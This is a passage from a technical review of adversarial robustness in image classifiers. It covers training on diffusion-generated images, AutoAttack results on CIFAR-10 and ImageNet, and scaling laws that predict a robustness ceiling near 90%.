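More recent work replaces the extra unlabelled photographs with images from a diffusion model. The model learns to remove noise from images, and can then make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022) describes the standard pipeline, which amounts to robust self-training on these generated images. If the generator takes the class as an input, each image comes with a label and pseudo-labels are unnecessary. The robust loss is usually TRADES. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used it with β = 5, ten attack steps, weight decay, label smoothing and weight averaging.

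The quality of the generator matters. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, improving on the previous records by 4.58 and 8.03 points. Their networks used no external photographs, yet beat earlier networks that did.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this recipe arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Their comparison supports this indirectly. With one million generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.35% to 63.96%. Without extra images, Rice and colleagues' networks lost about 8 points in the second half of a 200-epoch run. Huang and colleagues don't state which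 checkpoints they compare, so accuracy may still have declined somewhat within each run.

These results also bear on whether the gaps come from the data or from the training. A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so any useful information in its output must come from those images or from the generator's design. The original images therefore seem to contain enough information for much better robustness than adversarial training or TRADES achieves by using them directly.

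### How robustness grows with scale

These CIFAR-10 results are for AutoAttack at 8/255. The last row comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, and the others come from Huang, Chen and Lin's comparison, which includes results from earlier work.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | None | 84.62 | 55.27 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.43 | 63.96 |
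| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-B/2 with alignment | 50 million | 95.13 | 72.03 |
| Wide ResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The first million images bring by far the largest gain. The rows of the table also differ in network and training time, so they don't isolate the effect of data. Clean accuracy improves along with robustness, and the 95.13% in the table is close to what Raghunathan and colleagues measured for an ordinary network without extra data. As with the unlabelled photographs, a fair test of the trade-off would also train an ordinary network on the extra images.

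"Alignment" is Huang, Chen and Lin's method, which uses the diffusion model a second time. As the classifier trains on an attacked image, an extra loss term pushes its internal representation towards the one the diffusion model computes from a slightly noisy copy of the clean image. The method also works without generated images. It raised the first row's robust accuracy to 57.71% and its clean accuracy to 89.18%. With 50 million generated images, their transformer is 1.7 points behind the 2024 network, but it has about 86 million parameters, less than a third as many, and used a sixth of the generated images.

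On ImageNet, they fine-tuned two networks that others had already pre-trained, and generated four million extra images. The radius here is 4/255.

| | ConvNeXt-B, clean (%) | ConvNeXt-B, AutoAttack (%) | ViT-B/16, clean (%) | ViT-B/16, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.91 | 49.40 | 73.75 | 51.62 |
| With generated images | 74.40 | 54.34 | 74.67 | 54.88 |
| With generated images and alignment | 76.30 | 56.42 | 76.86 | 55.53 |

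Bartoldson and colleagues studied scale more systematically, by training eight Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images from seven generators. They fitted the test loss with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. (This β is an exponent, unrelated to the weight in TRADES.) E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. Both B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

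The best use of additional computing power depends on the quality of the generated images. With a good generator, a hundredfold increase in computation is best used to train a network about 13 times as large on about 7 times as many images. With the worst generator tested, the fit gives a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images, because additional poor images help less. A network with 79 million parameters, trained using these fits, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. This was 0.9 points higher than Wang, Pang and colleagues' network, with the same amount of training computation and less than a third of the parameters.

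Huang, Chen and Lin are less sure that image quality is the essential factor. They cite earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. In their own tests, networks trained on generated images needed 11 dimensions of their internal representation, instead of 14, to keep 99% of their clean accuracy.

The adversarial gap also means something different at this scale. In the experiments behind the scaling law, a network sees almost every image only once, so it has no chance to memorise the images. Its training accuracy, measured on each new image before the weight update, is in effect test accuracy on generated images. Any remaining gap between this accuracy and accuracy on real test images comes from the difference between generated and real images, so more images from the same generator cannot close it. The fitted E is consistent with this, at 0.56 for one of the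 best generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a scaling law in which the success rate of attacks falls by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The attacks are random perturbations, masks and image corruptions that don't search for the worst change, so the law is of little use for predicting accuracy under AutoAttack.

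### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors.

To find out why a ceiling should exist, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The team members' accuracy was 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. The team judged 727 images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed their original class. Of these, 39% seemed to show a different class, which misled most of the people as well as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

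If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The human figure comes from three colleagues and depends on which images fooled one particular network, which weakens this evidence. Still, the invalid images weaken the argument that a robust and accurate classifier must exist because people cannot see such small changes. Attacks on highly robust networks can produce changes within 8/255 that people can see.

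### Smoothness with extra data

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant does not remove the need for data. *LipNeXt* (2026) studies networks whose design limits this constant, which makes it possible to certify their robustness. These networks also showed robust overfitting on small datasets, and the remedy was again to add images from a diffusion model.

None of these studies measured both local smoothness and the generalisation gaps for robust self-training with unlabelled data. In their comparison, Yang and colleagues tested neither for full robust self-training. Carmon and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues, and Raghunathan and colleagues mainly report test accuracies and errors. The extra images would probably make a network smoother around new inputs, since the TRADES penalty then applies at eleven times as many points, but the larger training set could also lead to larger scores and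 a higher Lipschitz constant.
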